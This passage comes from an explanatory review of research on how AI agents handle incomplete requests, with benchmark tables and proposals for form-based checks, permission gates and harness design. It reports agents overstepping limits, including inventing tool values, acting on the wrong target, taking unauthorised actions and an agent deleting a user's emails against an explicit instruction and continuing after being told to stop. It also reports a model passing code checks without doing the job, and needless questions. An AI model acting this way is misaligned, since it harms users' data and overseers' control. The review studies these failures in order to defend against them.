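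Comparing that ordinary form with SAGE-Agent would show whether the calculation is worth its extra computing. It may not be, because a form has to fill every required slot eventually, so a clever order can't save many questions unless one answer settles several slots. Much of SAGE-Agent's advantage may come from having the model mark unknowns, a step an ordinary form could copy, or from stopping early and guessing. Until somebody compares them on the same requests, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that models make better calls when something leads them through the schema.

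### Newer models with a value missing

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides newer scores, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a popular test of tool use. Some BFCL tasks are copies of complete tasks with one piece of information or one tool removed at a known turn. Liu and Han paired each copy with its original and recorded whether the model tried to change something at that turn, such as by placing an order or writing a file. The copy lacked a value from the user in 107 of the 223 pairs and a tool in the other 116.

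| | Held back when something was missing | Held back when nothing was missing | Official BFCL score on the incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 78.0% | 16.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.8% | 10.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 8.5% | 52.5% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 59.2% | 2.2% | 50.7% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 59.2% | 7.6% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56.5% | 2.2% | 58.7% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 52.0% | 16.6% | 22.9% |

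The first two columns approximate a detection rate and a false-stop rate, although a model that did not go ahead may have looked something up or replied in prose instead of asking. All seven models had the tool descriptions in their input, yet even gpt-5.4 went ahead on 22% of the turns where something it needed was missing. The larger gemma model almost always went ahead on complete requests, but it also did so on about 41% of the incomplete ones.

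The official scores don't show which models hold back from calling a tool at the right time, because BFCL doesn't score the turn where the request is incomplete. Its simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, and a model fails the task if it asks at any other turn where the reference solution makes a call. When Liu and Han added one line telling gpt-5.4 not to ask, its official scores on the incomplete tasks and their complete originals rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in how well it distinguished complete requests from incomplete ones. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gave BFCL a simulated user who answers requests for confirmation, and models that ask gained up to four points.

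Scores on this test also depend heavily on the harness. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran BFCL's multi-turn tasks in its own harness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.4% instead of the published 36.3%.

Kovalenko and Redchych also added labels to the schemas to show whether each tool only reads data or changes something, and whether the change is destructive, such as deleting a file or moving money. The labels made no measurable difference to any of the eight models they tested. A warning in a schema is therefore not enough if only the model reads it, but code that reads the same label can block the call.

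### Finding a value nobody supplied

A harness that can't prevent invented values can still check for them before it runs a call. Checking afterwards is less reliable, because missing information is harder to notice when the call has succeeded. Yang and colleagues showed models 100 conversations in which the user had left out necessary information, together with the result of a call. GPT-4o recognised that information was missing in 96% of cases when the call had failed, but in 79% when it had succeeded with invented values. GPT-3.5 recognised it in only 7% of the cases where the call had succeeded.

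One option is to have another model judge each value. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such judges and found that they tend to accept a value if it appears in the text they can see and reject it otherwise. This causes the most errors with a schema's default values, which are often right even though the user never mentions them. When each judge was set to accept 80% of all correct values, the judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the request. A harness that asked the user about every rejected value would therefore ask many needless questions about defaults.

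The opposite error also occurs. In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues cut off the end of an earlier tool result, which hid the source of the correct value but left a wrong value visible. The four judges ranked the wrong value above the correct one more than half the time. Three of them were also tested with the full text, and separated right from wrong almost perfectly. Harnesses often shorten old tool results to save space, so a judge in a working system may well be given a shortened version.

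As a remedy, Ma and colleagues have a separate model read the whole history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge then compares the two values. On the controlled test, this raised all four judges' scores to between 98 and 99.6, on a scale where 50 is chance. The method takes another model call, and the separate model can be wrong. When the researchers gave the judges passages containing a wrong value, most of the judges became much more willing to accept it.

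Code can do part of this work by searching the conversation history for the value, much as it can check a quotation stored in a form. In one dataset of financial queries, 97.5% of the values visible in the conversation were correct, compared with 45% of those that matched nothing. That gap overstates how well the search works, because the researchers created the wrong values by altering correct ones according to rules. In a dataset of mistakes by real models, 75% of the visible values and 77% of the schema defaults were correct, so the search must also count the schema as a valid source.

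An ordinary text search can also find values in text that a judge wasn't given. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent booking a car passed on the correct vehicle number from an earlier search result. The number was at character 2,946 of the 8,560-character result, but the judges received only the first 1,000 characters, and all four judges shown in the example rejected it. A text search of the full result would have found the number.

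## What agents do when goals, facts or limits go unstated

Researchers can search the conversation to find out whether an agent invented a vehicle number. They can't find out this way that the agent should have left a file alone, because a tool call has no parameter for the limits on a job. They also can't find out that the agent did the wrong job, because every value in a call can be correct even when the call itself is a mistake. To measure these failures, researchers have to run whole tasks where they know what the person wanted and compare that with what the agent did.

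### One task in seven versions

For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and scheduling a meeting, from two existing benchmarks. They wrote a complete version of each task and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models (two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, plus GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

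A run counts as finished if the agent produced the required result by the required steps. It counts as within limits if the agent broke none of the limits in the complete version of the task, including any it never saw. A run succeeds if it meets both conditions. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

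| Version of the task | Finished | Within limits | Success | Asked a question | Estimated gain in success from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
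| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

The low scores for goals and context show that the agents seldom guessed the intended task, but their work may still have been good. For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file, and its ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. An agent that writes a good summary fails because the researchers wanted a line count.

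The version with a missing goal names the file and lists some restrictions but doesn't ask for anything. Although the gap is obvious, agents asked a question in fewer than a third of these runs. Many of the other runs just ended. The researchers looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. Of its 141 runs with a missing goal, 112 ended unfinished without breaking a limit, and the agent had asked for clarification in only 55 of those 112. So an agent that stops may leave the person with neither a result nor a question.

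When the context was unclear, agents tended to search. They used an average of 181,000 tokens when the context was ambiguous and 166,000 when it was missing, compared with 107,000 on complete tasks. Searching is sensible, since a missing fact may be in a file somewhere, but here it didn't make up for the unclear context.

### Guessing at the target

UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues built from 69 system-maintenance jobs, tests how agents behave as instructions get vaguer. Each job's instruction has 32 versions, which combine four levels of clarity about the intention, four about the target, and two about how far a mistake would spread. The system and the correct action are the same in every version of a job. The agents ran without a confirmation step. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and a small OpenAI coding model, so the results don't cover the strongest current models.

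A wrong target means the agent changed something other than the intended object. Excess scope means it did more than the job needed, for example by using a command that deletes too much. One run can have both faults. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and each cell compares the lowest level with the highest.

| Share of runs that acted | Target: exact, then vaguest | Intention: explicit, then vaguest | Possible damage: contained, then widespread |
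|---|---|---|---|
| Did the intended thing and no more | 67.9%, 8.6% | 50.9%, 29.4% | 42.4%, 43.0% |
| Wrong target | 9.6%, 75.1% | 31.9%, 50.4% | 37.3%, 37.6% |
| Excess scope | 31.4%, 87.0% | 47.3%, 66.3% | 54.9%, 54.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs had at least one of these faults, but this includes only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the figure is 27.0 to 46.3%.

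Agents did far more harm when the target was vague than when the intention was. An agent that knows which branch the person means can often work out what to do with it. An agent told to remove "the old one" has to guess which object is meant, and these agents usually guessed wrong. A user can prevent much of this harm by naming the object.

The last column is more worrying because the agents hardly changed their behaviour when the same operation targeted a shared or production system, where a mistake spreads and can't be undone. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and 64.0% when it would not. A question is worth asking when *prL* exceeds *c*, but these agents responded weakly to *p*, the chance of a wrong guess, and almost not at all to *L*, the loss from one. Code that identifies which tools touch production systems could add the missing caution, which would matter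 most where the stakes are highest. Excess scope occurred in 14 to 38% of runs on jobs that change a single object, such as a build file, but in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic jobs and 77% on infrastructure jobs.

The word "old" is itself risky. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests agents on harmless requests, four coding products each kept a different set of files, and three of them destroyed a file named `.env.old`. Files with names like that usually hold passwords and settings, and someone may have renamed this one specifically to keep it.

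### Reports that answer another question

A research agent's wrong guess is harder to notice than a wrongly deleted branch, because the agent still produces a well-written report. Wen and colleagues removed the scope, technical terms and stated preferences from questions in three research benchmarks, then gave the questions to three agents without hinting that anything was missing. The table shows how the agents responded when the researchers had removed everything they could, with ranges across the three benchmarks.

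| | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

These questions had the most information removed. When the researchers removed only the scope, such as a time period or a group of patients, no agent asked a clarifying question in more than 1.7% of runs. Removing the scope still lowered scores for most combinations of agent and benchmark.

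On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's average score against the original question fell from 0.61 to 0.22 with everything removed, and the other two agents' scores fell by about the same proportion. For the two agents that cite their sources, the share of cited documents that supported the claims beside them didn't change significantly, so checking the footnotes would not reveal the drop.

The agents' searches suggest how this happens. When the question gave them less information, they took fewer of their search words from it and used more that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had read. Those words presumably came from what they had learned in training. The agents also looked at more new documents but didn't use them more in later searches.

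DR Tulu's public version doesn't support a conversation, so the junior researchers whose queries Wen and colleagues studied had to submit every correction as a new question. This may partly explain why the agent didn't ask about what their queries left out, since they couldn't have replied.

### Questions depend on the harness

Even when a reply is possible, the software around a model affects whether the model asks a question. In AM-Bench, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Answers would therefore have helped more in NullClaw. With them, its estimated success rate would rise from 19.9% to 36.0%, overtaking Codex, which would rise from 22.2% to 29.6%.

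NullClaw didn't have the same effect on every model, so it doesn't follow that developers should choose a harness that leads models to ask more questions.

| Share of incomplete runs with a question | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |
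| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw than in OpenClaw, while DeepSeek V4 Pro asked nearly sixteen times as often in NullClaw. If NullClaw is excluded, average asking rates differ less between harnesses than between models. Agents in NullClaw asked more often than the average for the other harnesses, by about 6 percentage points on complete tasks and 17 points on incomplete ones, so most of the extra questions came on incomplete tasks.

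Ji and colleagues found a similar effect with a single model. The small OpenAI coding model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. They suspect Codex makes asking an obvious action, perhaps by offering a tool for it, but they didn't test this. AM-Bench doesn't isolate a cause either, because the four harnesses differ in their instructions, context handling and much else.

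These results aren't evidence about forms. A developer would put a form in the harness, which can keep a record outside the model's text and block an action. But the experiments compared harnesses as whole products and didn't add a schema of what each task needed, so the models still determined whether something was missing. With a form, an empty required slot triggers a question whichever model is running, and the table above shows no such consistency.

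### Limits that nobody stated

Asking questions helped least in AM-Bench when the instructions left out the limits. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a limit. Agents stayed within the limits in 4.7% of runs.

An agent's output may not show that it violated a limit. In a task about access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote identical reports, byte for byte, in all 12 runs that the researchers compared, although in some of them it had also opened private metadata and secret material. A manager reviewing the reports could not have told which runs involved a violation. The limits in these runs were stated or ambiguous, not missing.

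The zero in the success column may partly reflect how the requests were worded. In the paper's example, an agent must find times for a meeting. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials. The version with missing limits drops both warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following that instruction. If other tasks have similar wording, the result is better evidence of how easily people can authorise something by accident than of recklessness in agents.

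Suppose two people send the same request to agents with the same tools, but only one of them would object to the agent opening the packet. A check that uses only the request and the tools has no basis for treating the two cases differently. If it stops 30% of such requests, it will stop 30% of those with a hidden limit and 30% of those without one. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-stop rate, no matter how capable its model is.

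Doing better requires information that differs between the two cases, such as the file's owner, a confidentiality label, the organisation's rules or something the person said last month. General knowledge also helps. Most people would object to an agent opening a file of passwords, and a model may recognise this from the file's name. The researchers made the names and descriptions in these versions sound like ordinary parts of the task, which removed much of that help. Real systems usually aren't so misleading, though many sensitive files have ordinary names.

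The estimated gain of 3.2 points from answering the agents' questions is probably too high as well. Agents asked in 4.9% of these runs, and the estimate gives each of those runs the result of a complete task. This assumes that the reply would restore every missing limit and that the agent hadn't broken one before asking. But if an agent asks only where to save the file, few people would also tell it not to open the validation packet.

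### A standing question about access

A checklist can include a question about limits, such as "What may I read or delete?", for every task of a given kind, even when nothing in the request shows that a limit is missing. There is good reason to expect agents to use the answer, at least on short tasks. With complete instructions, AM-Bench's agents stayed within the limits in 98.7% of runs, compared with 46.6% across all tasks with ambiguous limits. In the ambiguous version of the meeting task, for example, the request prohibits "clearly" secret material, while the tool descriptions present the restricted items as useful.

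*DelegationBench* (2026) tests the use of written rules more directly. When a rule determined whether an agent should act or ask, three models chose correctly 97.3 to 100% of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. All six of their errors were needless questions. Rewriting the rules in a structured form did not reliably improve the results, so a plain sentence may work as well as a set of menus if a model will read it. Code that enforces a limit would still need the structured form. The test also asked models to judge a proposed action, and the paper cautions that such tests may overstate how carefully agents behave when they have tools to use.

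It is hard to get a good answer from the person, because nobody can prohibit touching a validation packet they have never heard of. This is a reason to have the item ask what the agent is allowed to do. If it asks "What must I leave alone?" and the person answers "nothing", the agent may touch everything, including whatever the person forgot. Asking "What may I read or delete?" is safer, because a person who names one folder puts everything else off limits, even the things they forgot. The agent will sometimes need a file outside that folder and have to ask, but it can then name the file, which a person can judge much more easily than an abstract category.

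*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes this arrangement under the name *delegation envelope*. An agent acts freely inside limits that someone approved in advance, asks at the boundary, and refers the matter to someone else or holds back outside it. Often the agent can't be certain whether an action falls inside. The paper therefore has it act only when

P(the action meets the agreed conditions) ≥ α(*R*)

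where *R* is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as *R* rises. A designer might require 80% for moving a file to a folder that the system keeps for 30 days, and 99.9% for deleting it permanently. (Those figures are invented.) A rule like this puts back the concern for consequences that UnderSpecBench's agents lacked, provided the probabilities are any good.

However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who wrote their own permission policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than a "human in the loop" group, who decided on actions as they arose. That comparison comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom had written policies, and the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

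The policy writers also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them as a prompt, compared with 40.3% in the human-in-the-loop group. They may have been more lenient because they trusted their policy to have caught anything serious. Or the strictest writers' policies may have already blocked these actions, leaving more permissive people to see the prompts. Either way, even the human-in-the-loop group approved many overreaching actions, so having people approve each action isn't a reliable safeguard on its own.

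Asking the standing question before every task would also mean a false-stop rate of 100% on tasks where the limits were already clear. Storing the answer for each folder or project, and showing it to the person when a new task begins, would reduce the number of questions but carry forward any mistake in the first answer.

### Limits implied by the request

Many limits are implied rather than stated. If someone asks which emails they could delete, most colleagues would know to send a list and not delete anything yet. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep such limits. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, expanded them into 286 tasks, and listed the specific actions that the person hadn't authorised for each. In one task, an agent that is allowed to consult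 a programming forum about an error publishes sensitive code there under the user's name.

Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. It was about the same, 19.1%, among runs in which the agent finished the task. Reasoning effort also made little difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high.

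As in UnderSpecBench, the stakes had little effect on how often agents overstepped. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures within the job led agents to overstep more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

The 19.2% isn't a rate for everyday work, because the researchers chose situations that had tempted agents before. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents a different temptation, shortcuts that went beyond their authority. The more capable models took them in 43 to 61% of cases, although an agent had already completed most of the tasks properly.

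Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that asking helps. Their agents could consult a simulated user, who refused any unauthorised action they proposed. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of work. But asking may not be what reduced overstepping, because some tasks may both invite a question and give agents less reason to overstep. An agent that asks about one thing can also still overstep on another, as happened in the 14.0% of runs.

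A check has more information here than in AM-Bench's hardest versions, because the request's verb conveys the limit. A fixed rule could map "suggest", "check" and "look through" to read-only access, and the harness could withhold the delete tool until the person asks for a deletion. A language model would handle wordings that the rule's author didn't foresee. For the shared drive, though, "clean up" implies permission to change something but doesn't specify what.

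### What people notice and report

Benchmarks count the failures that researchers thought to look for. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from users' complaints. The researchers collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, mostly from communities interested in coding or running their own models, and found 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent handled a task. They sorted the 6,623 failures in those posts into 23 categories, a scheme they call MANDATE.

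| Category | Share of reported failures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% | 863 |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% | 498 |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% | 276 |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 1.2% | 81 |

On Reddit, reports of agents taking serious steps without asking were more than three times as common as reports of needless questions. Needless questions may not be the rarer problem, though, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. The ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants in a follow-up survey had experienced each one.

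The survey of 73 experienced users is more useful for weighing the two errors. They rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Acting without asking was among the failures they rated both more serious and harder to notice than average. Across the 23 categories, the more serious a failure seemed, the less confident people were of spotting it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and many were imagining a failure they hadn't experienced, so the individual ratings are rough. But the pattern fits the identical access-log reports and the well-cited answers to the wrong question. Users see a needless question immediately but may never discover a silent assumption, so counting complaints will make a check that asks too much look worse than one that asks too little.

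The largest number in the table concerns instructions that people did give. They reported more of these failures than the next two categories combined.

### A stated limit that went missing

In February 2026, an agent broke a limit that its user had stated. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes what Yue wrote on X, she then used it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails and carried on after she told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

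Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test one. The agent probably didn't wait for her go-ahead because the harness had dropped that instruction when it shortened the conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. When Yue later asked the agent if it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and had broken it. That reply is weak evidence that the instruction had been kept, since her question had just repeated it.

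This request stated the goal, the inbox and the limit, so even a perfect detector of gaps would have found nothing missing. The high compliance with stated limits in AM-Bench offers little reassurance about such a case, because those runs lasted at most five minutes and a harness had less need to discard anything. Zhang and colleagues' runs had the same time limit.

Repeating the rule to the model might have helped, but would still have relied on the model to follow it. A harness could instead have recorded "approval: not given" as form state, outside the text that it shortens, and blocked the delete and archive tools until Yue changed that entry. The agent could then have forgotten the instruction without deleting any emails. Similarly, a stop command sent from her phone would need to trigger code that ends the run, rather than add another message for the model to read.

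## Combining a form, a checklist and a model

Code could have blocked the delete tool until Yue approved, but recognizing that "suggest emails to delete" isn't permission to delete them takes some understanding of language. A combined check uses a model to interpret the request and code to keep the record and control access to the tool.

### A working order

1. Code sorts the actions that the task might involve by whether the system can undo them.
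2. A model extracts values from the request, with a quotation for each, and writes "unknown" where the request gives none.
3. Code checks the source of each value, runs the checklist's lookups, and blocks any action whose required values lack a good enough source.
4. In a separate call, the model looks for gaps that the form and checklist don't cover.
5. The harness merges the gaps and ranks them by the expected loss from a wrong guess.
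6. For each gap, the harness asks, states an assumption or proceeds, depending on whether a question would prevent more loss than it causes. Any reply goes back to step 2.

Sorting comes first because it determines how careful the other steps must be. Code should do the sorting, not the model, since the agents tested in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when a mistake would spread as when it wouldn't.

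Code can also remove actions that can't succeed. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes the customer-care assistant at Wix, a website builder. Three customers may all write "I want to connect a domain" when one already has a domain connected, one is on a free plan and one doesn't own the site. Asking them which domain they mean would waste their time, because the procedure would abort. Code checks the account and hides such procedures, and the model chooses from the rest. When the researchers replayed 1,000 conversations in which code had blocked a relevant procedure and showed the model every option, it chose a blocked one in 78.

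Extraction needs a model because people don't answer in the order of the form. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from patients' phone calls, where an answer may be spread over several turns and the transcript contains errors. The model also needs a way to leave a slot empty. *PyTOD* (2025), a dialogue system, turns slots into questions and has the model write "unanswerable" if the conversation doesn't contain the answer.

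For the source check, *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) suggests a short list of acceptable origins: the user's request, a reasonable inference from its context, or an earlier tool result. Finding the same word somewhere isn't enough, since a traveller's records that mention Manchester only in an old hotel booking don't establish that the traveller is flying from there. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026), which defends agents against planted values, therefore traces each value to the facts it depends on, and those facts to a particular passage. Code can confirm that the passage exists, but a model or a person has to judge whether it supports the value.

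The ranking can start with a few fixed tiers. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's game-coaching agent, which compares what a player asks for with what the player owns. Code labels a missing required item "hard", a secondary mismatch "soft" and a matter of style a "hint". A harness for requests could ask the user about hard gaps, state an assumption about soft ones and ignore hints.

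### What two checks do together

In the earlier example, the form detects 60% of gaps and wrongly stops 5% of complete requests, while the model detects 80% of gaps and wrongly stops 30% of complete requests. If their errors are independent and the harness stops whenever either check flags a request, the combination misses only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of gaps. But it also wrongly stops 33.5% of complete requests, because only 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5% pass both checks.

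The harness could instead stop only when both checks flag the request. The false-stop rate then falls to 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%, but the detection rate falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, lower than with either check alone. The table gives the totals for 1,000 requests, 200 of which have a gap. Each question has a penalty of 1, and each missed gap has a penalty of *L*.

| Stop when | Gaps missed | Questions asked | Total penalty |
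|---|---|---|---|
| the form flags | 80 | 160 | 80*L* + 160 |
| the model flags | 40 | 400 | 40*L* + 400 |
| either flags | 16 | 452 | 16*L* + 452 |
| both flag | 104 | 108 | 104*L* + 108 |

Requiring both flags gives the lowest total when *L* is between about 1.1 and 2.2. The form alone is best from about 2.2 to 4.6, and stopping on either flag is best from about 4.6 to 34. Above that, asking everyone is best. Using the model alone is never the best choice here.

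*ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of making a second check stricter. It tested an assistant at Adobe on 100 real queries that an existing detector had already flagged. Specialised detectors, such as one that finds names matching several database entries, pass their results to a model that decides whether to ask a question. The system asked for clarification on about 64% of the queries that needed it and 19% of those that didn't. When the model received only some examples, without the detectors' results, the figures were about 83% and 79%. The team preferred the first result because it wanted to avoid needless questions.

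A flag doesn't have to lead to a question, though. Suppose the form's flags stop the action to ask a question, while the model's additional flags only produce notes that state an assumption. In the example, that gives 160 questions and 292 notes. If a note has a penalty of 0.1, the person spots 90% of wrong assumptions, and undoing one has a penalty of 1, the total is about 22*L* + 247. This is lower than every total in the table when *L* is between about 1.7 and 32. If people spot only half of the wrong assumptions, the range shrinks to about 2 to 7. The arrangement works only for actions that the system can undo, which is another reason to sort them first.

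### Why checks miss the same gaps

The 8% figure holds only if the form and the model miss gaps independently. In medicine, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when the results of two tests depend positively on each other, the second test is less sensitive among the cases that the first one missed. If the model misses 20% of all gaps but 40% of those that the form misses, the two together miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of gaps, not 8%. Adding the model's questions to the form's is then worthwhile only when *L* is above about 5.8, up from 4.6.

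The harmful effect of dependence reverses when both tests must be positive, as Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. With the same overlap, the rule that requires both flags would catch 56% of gaps instead of 48%.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. Together, the nine gave about as much information as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a different panel of ten at about 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap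 more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a second model from the same company is a poor choice for a second opinion.

Two methods applied to the same model also tend to miss the same gaps. In Liu and Erdelt's experiment with GLM-4.5-Air, introspection and sampling together missed 30% of the gaps. They would have missed about 15% if their misses had been independent.

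A form and a model might miss fewer of the same things, because a form fails on whatever its author didn't list, and a model can look for those omissions. Much of this advantage disappears if the same model fills in the form. A model that reads "next Friday" only as 11 December, when it could also mean the 18th, will enter that date and is then unlikely to report the ambiguity when asked to look for gaps. Using a different model for step 4 would help a little, but giving it different evidence, such as the traveller's calendar, should help more.

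### Split systems against a model alone

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison for missing values, using two customer support agents. One agent received a company's whole procedure in a single prompt. For the other, code tracked the current step, showed the model only that step's instructions and tools, and chose the next step from the tool's result. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order.

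With GPT-4o, both agents scored 0.87 when the customer supplied everything. When the customer withheld a required value, the single-prompt agent scored 0.31 and the code-controlled agent 0.53. The code helped with incomplete requests, but the code-controlled agent still failed often on them. The researchers' company, Observe.AI, uses this design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) left the agent in charge but added gates that check its tool calls before they run. They used a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, no tool reported an error. Four gates that compared each proposed change with the policy and the database raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.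 The newer gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. Gates didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced its rules.

A model working alone also has trouble with long forms. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had chatbots interview simulated patients. On a 53-question form with branching, Qwen-Plus ended the interview early 20 times and skipped or missed questions 13 times. When code chose the next questions and the model only phrased them and extracted the answers, accuracy stayed high on the longer forms. Interviews also took 47% fewer turns on average, but mainly because the second system grouped related questions, which can be done without code choosing them.

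In Tencent's agent, too, the form-like part accounts for only some of the gain. The complete system avoided advice that contradicted the player's situation in 83.5% of conversations, compared with 26.5% for an ordinary agent with tools. Comparing slots raised the figure from 46.5% to 56.5%. The rest of the gain came from loading the game's state sooner and keeping track of earlier advice.

A model can also meet a rule's conditions without doing the job. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that one small model, Ministral 8B, passed checks made by code in 86.8% of conversations, mostly by calling the required tools and reaching an end. Model judges, which also assessed whether it had followed the procedure and solved the problem, passed it in 10.8%. GPT-5.4 passed the code's checks in 90.6% of conversations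 and the judges' in 45.0%.

### Who asks, and in what order

A system with several agents has to decide which one should ask for missing information. *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which a supervisor agent reads each message first and asks about general matters, such as which service the person wants or how many people are coming. Once those are clear, it passes the request to a specialist in restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis or attractions, which can search a database and asks about details such as the cuisine. Only one agent asks per turn. Each agent is a language model with a written list of the kinds of gap it should handle.

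The researchers ran 1,000 test conversations five times with GPT-4o and a simulated user.

| Who may ask | Average success | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.7% | 6.53 |
| Specialists only | 54.9% | 5.53 |
| Supervisor only | 55.5% | 5.11 |
| Both | 58.4% | 4.86 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.8 points compares the best of the five runs, while the average gain is 4.7. Questions shortened the conversations, presumably because the agents had less to correct later. The supervisor's general questions seem to matter most. Without its instructions on ambiguity, success fell to 52.2%, below the version in which no agent asked questions. Without the specialists' instructions on missing details, success fell by only 2.2 points. For the flight, the supervisor would ask whether the traveller wants a new booking or a change to an existing one. Once the harness has chosen a form,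 the form can't detect that ambiguity.

In *Prism*, Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026) describe a system that divides a task into elements and arranges them in layers, so that a question comes later if its options depend on an earlier answer. For a holiday, the destination and dates come before the activities, so the system doesn't suggest diving somewhere too cold for it. Each layer becomes one table of questions with suggested answers. The layers come from a collection of 429 kinds of task. GPT-4o proposed the dependencies for these tasks, and people checked them.

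The table gives results for complex tasks, using methods built on the same small Llama model.

| | Mostly one question at a time | All questions in one table | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conflict rate | 39.0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |
| Needed details covered | 46.2% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
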